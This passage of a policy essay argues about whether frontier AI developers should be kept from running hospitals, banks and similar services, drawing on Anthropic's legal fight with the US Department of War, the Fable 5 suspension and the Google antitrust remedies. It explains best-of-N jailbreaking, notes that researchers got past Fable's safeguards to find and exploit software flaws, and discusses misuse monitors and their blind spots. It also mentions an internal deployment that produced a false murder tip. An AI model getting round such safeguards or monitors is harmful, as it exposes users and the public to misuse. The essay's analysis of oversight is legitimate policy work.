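- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.
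- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department then gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department was relying on two different laws.
- **27 August:** The California court struck down the designation under one law.
- **25 September:** A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one.

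The California court found that Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, alter a deployed copy or shut it down. The department and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before anyone used it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The judge concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

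The D.C. Circuit judges applied a broader law, under which a supplier's motives do not matter. Anthropic told them it had no "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use old versions forever. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage and deception, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

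On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The second designation remains in force. Even the California ruling left the department free to change suppliers, and the department planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Other federal agencies were still using Anthropic's models in August, according to TechSpot.

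The case shows how little a developer can do once an operator runs its own copy of a model. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract or train the next version differently, but it couldn't check whether the department was keeping to the terms. Its refusal applied only to its own model, and Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

Separation did bring the disagreement into the open. If one company had both built the model and run the operation, an engineer who thought the model was not ready would have had the same boss as the person who wanted to use it. That boss could have settled the matter quickly, and no court would have examined the reasons. But the Department of War can declare a developer a threat to national security, which gives it far more power over its suppliers than a hospital has. Hospitals are more likely to be in the position of Anthropic's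 customers in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable and its less restricted sister model, Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

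The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find weaknesses in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including one from OpenAI, and found that they could write the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

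A hospital whose alarm used Fable would have lost the alarm on a Friday evening, without warning and for a reason unrelated to medicine. The hospital could have switched the alarm to an older Claude model, but only after retesting. Few hospitals can have depended on a model that was three days old, so the withdrawal probably did patients little harm. The same order would be much more dangerous if it covered a model that thousands of wards had used for a year. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to examine how deeply they had built such models into their systems and to plan for interruptions.

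Common ownership would not have protected the hospital, because the order would still have applied to its foreign doctors and nurses if Anthropic had owned it. Where the model was hosted would have mattered more. The military could have kept running its copy of Claude whatever Anthropic did, and a hospital could do the same with an open-weight model on its own machines. However, nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

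The military also had up to six months to replace a model it called a national security risk, while Fable's customers had no time to replace theirs. Governments could require a notice period before a developer withdraws a model that hospitals rely on. They would need an exception for models too dangerous to leave running, and the June order shows that a government may invoke such an exception on disputed evidence.

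### Customers' data and the search for misuse

A developer can stop only the misuse it notices, and some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. If each version has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An automatic check that examines each request separately and then deletes it can't connect the 300 attempts.

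But many hospitals and banks want zero data retention, meaning that the developer deletes their requests and the model's answers after processing them. On 9 June, Anthropic stopped offering this for Fable and Mythos and began keeping the data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff cannot normally read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one, for example when an automatic system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

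Customers were furious, and a consultant quoted in *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) described "an almost allergic reaction". Some organisations have legal duties that restrict who may see their records. Others worry that the developer will use what it learns to compete with them, although OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on business customers' data without permission. Some companies are turning to open models they can run themselves, which would leave the developer unable to monitor for misuse.

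Under a separation rule, a bank could risk less by sharing a month of records with the developer of its model, because the developer could never open a competing bank. The bank would still have to keep its customers' information confidential, so the rule would not remove every obstacle to sharing.

Both developers have since proposed technical compromises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automatic checks that look for patterns across related requests. The data can stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the problem, which it uses to decide whether to act. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system in which alerts go directly to the customer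 and the customer's own staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce it in stages from autumn 2026 and restored zero data retention for eligible customers until the system is ready.

Leaving the investigation to the customer works well when a thief has stolen a bank's passwords, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but badly when the bank's own managers are misusing the model. OpenAI's version handles the second case better because OpenAI still gets a signal it can act on, though its staff must decide what to do without seeing what the customer did.

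Neither system would detect a faulty sepsis alarm. Both check for signs of misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords, and an alarm that fails to go off while a patient deteriorates produces no such signs. A developer could therefore detect all misuse at a hospital and still miss every medical error. To catch those errors, the developer would also need the hospital to send it patients' outcomes.

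### What regulators can do

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders to most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. This is a fair description of the independent evaluators that developers invite in, but it's less true of governments, as the June order showed.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to a developer whether or not it owns any hospitals. But the Commission has been able to use them for only four months, and a recall would leave hospitals with the same problem as Fable's withdrawal.

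The United States relies more on agreements with developers. Before Fable's release, American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Even so, the government learned of Amazon's technique within three days of the release. Anthropic has since promised government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

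This arrangement leaves a gap between testing and enforcement. The testers understand the models but work by agreement with the companies, while export controls can stop a model within hours but are a crude safety tool. The June order distinguished Americans from foreigners but did not distinguish legitimate users, such as hospitals, from hackers. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The testing it has promised also concentrates on national security, so a model could pass and still be bad at recognising sepsis.

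Hospital and bank regulators know much more about that kind of failure, but they usually have authority only over the hospital or bank itself. Suppose a hospital inspector suspects that an update has made an alarm miss cases. An independent hospital can hand over its patients' records but not the developer's test results, and the developer can refuse to provide them because it isn't a hospital. If the developer owns the hospital, the inspector can ask one company for both and threaten the hospital's licence if it refuses. Common ownership can therefore give a hospital regulator more influence over a developer than separation would. The threat is weaker in a town with only one hospital, because the inspector can't easily close it.

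Supporters of separation argue that two simple companies are easier to supervise than one complicated one. The 2022 review of Britain's bank ring-fence gives this some support, as it found that the ring-fence had made the large retail banks easier to supervise. Separation would also mean that inspectors didn't have to untangle dealings between a hospital and its parent company, and it would let them compare independent hospitals that had chosen different models. But they would still have just as many hospitals to inspect, and the model would be just as hard to understand. They would also have to study the contract between the two companies. Before the Hatfield rail crash, responsibility for the track broke down in such a contract.

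A government could instead give hospital regulators a legal right to see the test results and update history of any model that hospitals use for serious decisions, whoever owns the hospitals. American bank supervisors already have a version of this power, because federal law lets them examine outside companies that perform certain services for banks.

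## Where a separation rule would draw the line

A regulator can inspect a model whoever owns the hospital that uses it. A separation rule depends on who owns and runs what, so its drafters have to define a developer, a high-stakes service and the ties they want to forbid. A plain version might read:

> No company that trains a frontier model may run a service in which an AI failure could kill or injure people, ruin them financially or interrupt an essential service.

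If the ban extended to any business in which the company holds a majority of the votes, it would give odd results in several of these cases, even though the draft looks clear.

| Case | Would the draft cover it? | Should a rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital buys a model that the developer hosts | Unclear | No |
| A developer's engineers work inside a bank | No | Only if they effectively decide who gets a loan |
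| A developer owns most of a services company | Only if the company runs the systems it builds | Yes, in that situation |
| A consumer chatbot answers medical questions | Yes | No, unless it can act on its own advice |
| A developer owns a drug company | Not before human trials | Probably not |
| A developer's sister company runs robotaxis | No | Probably not |
| A developer uses its models in its own work | No | No, but other rules should |
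| A hospital runs an open-weight model itself | No, unless it adapts the model | No |

The word "service" makes it unclear whether the rule covers hosting. If the developer's servers fail, the hospital's sepsis alarm goes silent, so a lawyer could argue that hosting is a service in which a failure could kill. On that reading, a hospital could use only models that it or an independent cloud company hosted. But the hospital still decides how to treat the patient, and requiring the developer to give notice before changing or withdrawing a version would deal with much of the danger.

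At BBVA, an OpenAI engineer helped build the credit tool and the bank kept control of lending decisions, so the draft allows the arrangement. But if the engineer also set the score below which the software rejects an applicant, and nobody at the bank knew how to change it, the bank would control its lending only formally. To cover this case, an inspector would have to judge how much control the bank's staff actually had, much as inspectors under the Volcker rule have to judge why a trader bought a bond.

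The ban covers the OpenAI Deployment Company because OpenAI controls it. So far the company builds systems for its customers to run, but it would break the rule if it took over a bank's loan desk under contract. Ode could legally do the same work because Anthropic's stake seems too small for the ban to apply. Borrowers would gain little from a rule that treated the two firms differently.

Read literally, the draft would ban ChatGPT. People ask chatbots about chest pains and drug doses, and a wrong answer can kill. A developer could comply only by refusing such questions, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask. The user decides what to do with the answer, so rules about the quality of medical advice fit this case better. They no longer do if the chatbot can renew a prescription or move somebody's savings, because it then carries out the decision.

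Anthropic's drug company, Mithril, cannot harm patients while it is testing only on mice. The draft rule would start to apply when human trials began, forcing Anthropic to sell its drug programmes just as they became promising. By then, regulators and ethics boards would be reviewing the trials anyway. The more immediate worry is that Anthropic also supplies rival drug companies. Requiring it to give them equal access to its models would address that without a sale.

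A gap in the rule's drafting exempts Waymo, because Google trains Gemini but Google's parent, Alphabet, controls Waymo. Extending the ban to every company in a corporate group would close the gap, but it would also force Alphabet to sell a taxi service that, by Waymo's own figures, is much safer than human drivers. The conflict of interest behind the rule is also weak in this case, because Waymo drives with its own specialised system, and a flaw in that system would do little damage to Gemini's sales.

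A separation rule could cover internal deployment, such as the work that led to Anthropic's false murder tip, only by prohibiting developers from using their own models.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is already about as independent of the developer as it can be, but the rule might treat the hospital itself as a developer. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its patients' records, it has in some sense trained a frontier model, and the draft would then forbid it to operate as a hospital. A size threshold would prevent this, such as the $1 billion a year in AI research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

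A second draft could fix most of these problems:

> If a group of companies spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI, no company in the group may have the final say, through shares, staff or contracts, over high-stakes decisions about other people when those decisions rely on the group's own frontier models.

This version covers a loan desk that a developer runs under contract, and leaves out hosting, ordinary chatbots and Waymo. It also lets a developer own a hospital that uses another company's model. But it is harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to interpret "final say" and "rely on".

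### Tests and loopholes

The reach of Jayapal's charter framework depends on the definition of "AI company," which Broadband Breakfast notes the framework doesn't provide. On a broad reading, a bank that trained its own fraud-detection model would be an AI company, and the framework bars AI companies from owning banks. Amazon develops AI models and is also a giant retailer, so the ban on owning retailers could split it in two. On a narrow reading that covered only companies whose main business is AI, Amazon and Google might not be covered at all.

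Lawmakers could choose among several tests for when a developer is too close to a deployer. The easiest to check is how much of the deployer the developer owns. But a developer that owns no part of a deployer can still take much of its profit through the price it charges for the model. If a hospital would make $5 million a year before paying for its AI, a developer that charged $4 million a year for the model would collect 80% of that profit.

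A test based on who controls the decision comes closer to what matters for patients. A developer could evade it by running a clinic's triage and having a doctor who works for someone else approve each result. A doctor who approves 400 results in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. American medicine has long had this problem. Many states forbid ordinary companies to practise medicine, so investors set up management companies that handle staff, billing and equipment for practices that doctors own on paper. Oregon passed a law in 2025 to limit how much control such companies may have.

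Lawmakers could instead cap the share of a developer's revenue that comes from high-stakes services. That would let small experiments continue, but it would favour large developers. Under a 5% cap, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could earn $2.5 billion a year from hospitals, while one with $1 billion could earn only $50 million. A developer near the cap could also buy an unrelated business to raise its total revenue, much as American banks moved permitted work into their securities subsidiaries. A service is also no safer for patients because it brings in a small share of its developer's revenue.

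A rule that lists the barred sectors is simple to understand but invites relabelling. A developer barred from owning hospitals might open "wellness centres". One barred from banking could make all the loan decisions for a small bank that contributed little except its licence.

Broader wording would close some of these loopholes. Jayapal's earlier bill, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act (2021), would have barred large online platforms from running any business that created a "conflict of interest". The Congressional Research Service warns in *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) that separation rules are more likely than neutrality rules to ban harmless or useful conduct. A ban on every conflict of interest would also be harder to enforce than most separation rules, because someone would have to decide what counts as a conflict.

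Under American banking law, a company controls a bank if it holds 25% of a class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. Below 25%, the Federal Reserve can still find a "controlling influence" based on factors such as shared managers, board seats and how much business the two do with each other. A similar rule might cover Anthropic's stake in Ode, but it would need an agency with the staff and expertise to make those judgements.

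### Milder rules for a single owner

If lawmakers let a developer keep its hospitals, they could still require functional separation. The hospitals would have their own managers, whose bonuses depended on patient outcomes rather than on sales of the model. The bonuses matter because dividing the work changes little when the same person still collects the profit, as happened with Taiwan's on-site pharmacists.

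Information barriers would stop the developer's own hospitals from learning about the next model before their rivals did, and stop the developer from passing rival hospitals' records to them. But safety information has to cross the barrier quickly. If a nurse finds that the alarm misses sepsis in patients on a heart drug, the model's engineers need to know that day. The rule could let such reports through as long as the developer sent the same warning to every other hospital using the model.

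A ring-fence would protect the hospitals' capital, but even a well-funded hospital would lose its alarm if the developer went bankrupt and switched off its servers. The ring-fenced company would therefore need a licence to keep using the model, a copy on servers it controlled, and people who could run it while the hospital found a replacement.

Equal access would require the developer to offer other hospitals the same version on the same day, at the same price and speed. Narechania and Sitaraman describe an old way to enforce equal prices, in which a regulated company publishes its prices and may not charge anyone a different amount. They also suggest a common technical interface across suppliers, which would make switching models cheaper for customers.

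A recent American court order shows how much detail equal access can require. After finding that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, the court ordered it to supply search results to "qualified competitors" for five years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) explains that these companies must meet security and privacy standards and show that they plan to invest and compete. A competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its searches in the first year, and a falling share after that, so that it has to build its own search engine. A hospital should not face such a cap, since nobody expects it to train a frontier model. But a developer could reasonably require hospitals to meet similar security standards.

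An outside monitor could test whether the developer was obeying the rule, for example by sending the same 1,000 patient charts, with names removed, through the developer's own hospital and a rival. If the model judged 90% correctly for one and 86% for the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The monitor would have to disguise the test, because a developer that recognised the charts could treat both hospitals equally just for the test.

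### BT and Openreach

Britain has used functional separation in telecommunications for more than twenty years. BT, the former state monopoly, owned the telephone wires into most British homes and sold phone and broadband services over them. Rivals such as TalkTalk had to rent those wires from BT and complained of poor treatment. In 2005 the regulator, Ofcom, was ready to refer BT to the competition authorities, which could have broken it up. Ofcom instead accepted more than 230 legally binding promises from BT.

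BT put its local network into a division called Openreach, which opened in January 2006 with its own managers, offices and brand. BT promised to restrict the flow of commercial information between Openreach and the rest of the company, and to link Openreach managers' bonuses to Openreach's own performance. Its most important promise was "equivalence of inputs". For key products, BT's retail business had to order the same thing as its rivals, at the same price, through the same computer systems and with the same waiting times, so if the ordering system broke down, BT's own customers suffered too. The Equality of Access Board, a committee with a majority of independent members, checked whether BT kept its promises.

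Rivals went on to connect millions of homes using their own equipment in BT's exchanges, although lower rental prices also helped. But the promises mainly governed how Openreach sold the network it already had. BT's senior managers still controlled how much Openreach invested and where. In 2016 Ofcom concluded that BT could still favour its retail business in those decisions, and that Openreach did not consult its other customers enough. An equal right to order fibre did not help a rival in a town where BT had not laid any.

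In 2017 BT agreed to turn Openreach into a separate company inside the group, with its own board made up mostly of independent directors. About 32,000 employees moved to it the following year. BT kept all the shares and still sets the overall budget, and Ofcom created a unit to monitor the arrangement. Ofcom had considered requiring a full split, which some rivals wanted, but thought it would be more costly and disruptive, partly because of BT's pension scheme. Ofcom also took until 2017 to fine BT £42 million because Openreach had underpaid the compensation it owed rivals for late business lines in 2013 and 2014.

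An AI rule could easily copy the shared ordering system. A developer's own hospitals would have to reach the model through the same interface as every other hospital, so any slowdown would affect their patients too. The problem with investment would be harder to solve, because the developer could design its next model around the diseases that its own hospitals treat most. Other hospitals would get the new model on the same day and at the same price, but it would suit them less well. They could switch to another developer, though, whereas most of BT's rivals had no other wires to rent.

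### A new law or an antitrust case

A government could try to separate developers from hospitals by suing under existing competition law. In the United States, it would first have to prove that a developer had illegally gained or protected a monopoly, since owning a hospital is not an offence. Recent cases against Google suggest that a court might refuse a breakup even then.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly. It had been paying companies such as Apple more than $26 billion a year to make Google the automatic choice on their devices and browsers. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which accounts for about 20% of American searches. He refused in September 2025, and the Congressional Research Service identifies four main reasons:

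- Courts should order a sale only with great caution, and the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail.
- The evidence linking Google's illegal conduct to its monopoly was not strong enough for so severe a remedy, because Google had also succeeded by making a good search engine.
- Google's illegal contracts had not shut rivals out of Chrome, and most of Chrome's users were outside the United States, although the case concerned only the American market.
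- Chrome depended so heavily on Google's engineers and systems that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

AI also influenced Mehta's decision, because AI companies had become possible competitors to Google. MLex quotes him as writing that "GenAI changed the course of this case". He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and some of its AI products, and made Google share data with competitors, but did not order a sale. The order lasts six years, and a technical committee helps oversee it. In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, Melamed (2025) called the refusal to order a breakup correct.

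The Justice Department and a group of states appealed against the ruling in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). By October they had dropped their demand that Google divest Chrome. In their brief, they instead ask for a ban on Google's payments for automatic placement. Google is appealing against the finding that it broke the law. The two sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing about how far the existing order goes.

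A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused to break up Google's advertising technology business in September 2026. She had found that Google illegally tied its advertising exchange, where publishers sell space on their websites, to the software publishers use to manage that space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) criticises the decision. According to Montoya, Brinkema thought a sale too complex and faulted the government for not having secured a buyer. Google must instead let competing exchanges connect on equal terms for six years, under a court-appointed monitor. Montoya points out that Google had repeatedly found new unfair practices after dropping old ones.

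The Justice Department had warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect". ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) cites Google's estimate that its advertising technology handles 55 million requests per second. A monitor checking whether a developer gave rival hospitals slower or weaker answers would face a similar problem. Constantin's *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (2026) reports that the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in 2025 and took the preliminary view that only a sale of part of that business would end the conflicts of interest. American enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

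Some of Mehta's reasons would apply less strongly to a hospital, which has its own building, staff and licence and would probably be easier to sell than Chrome. Competition authorities could also try to block a developer from buying a hospital, which would avoid a messy breakup later. But they would have to show that the purchase threatened competition, and the risk that the hospital would hide its owner's mistakes would not normally be enough. Merger law also would not stop a developer from opening a new clinic.

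A new statute could address safety directly and apply before anyone had broken the law. Under Jayapal's framework, for example, the government could act on a breach of the charter without first proving an illegal monopoly. Existing law already imposes some separation in banking. Its limits on what a bank's owner may do would keep a frontier developer from buying most American banks unless it gave up its AI business.

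The main difficulty is passing such a law. The House Judiciary Committee approved Jayapal's 2021 bill, but it never became law. A new ban would probably face lawsuits, as the Arkansas pharmacy law did. The cost of complying would depend heavily on timing. Few developers own high-stakes services today, so a ban would force few sales. If developers spend the next ten years building hospitals around their own models and records systems, those hospitals could become as hard to detach as Chrome is from Google.
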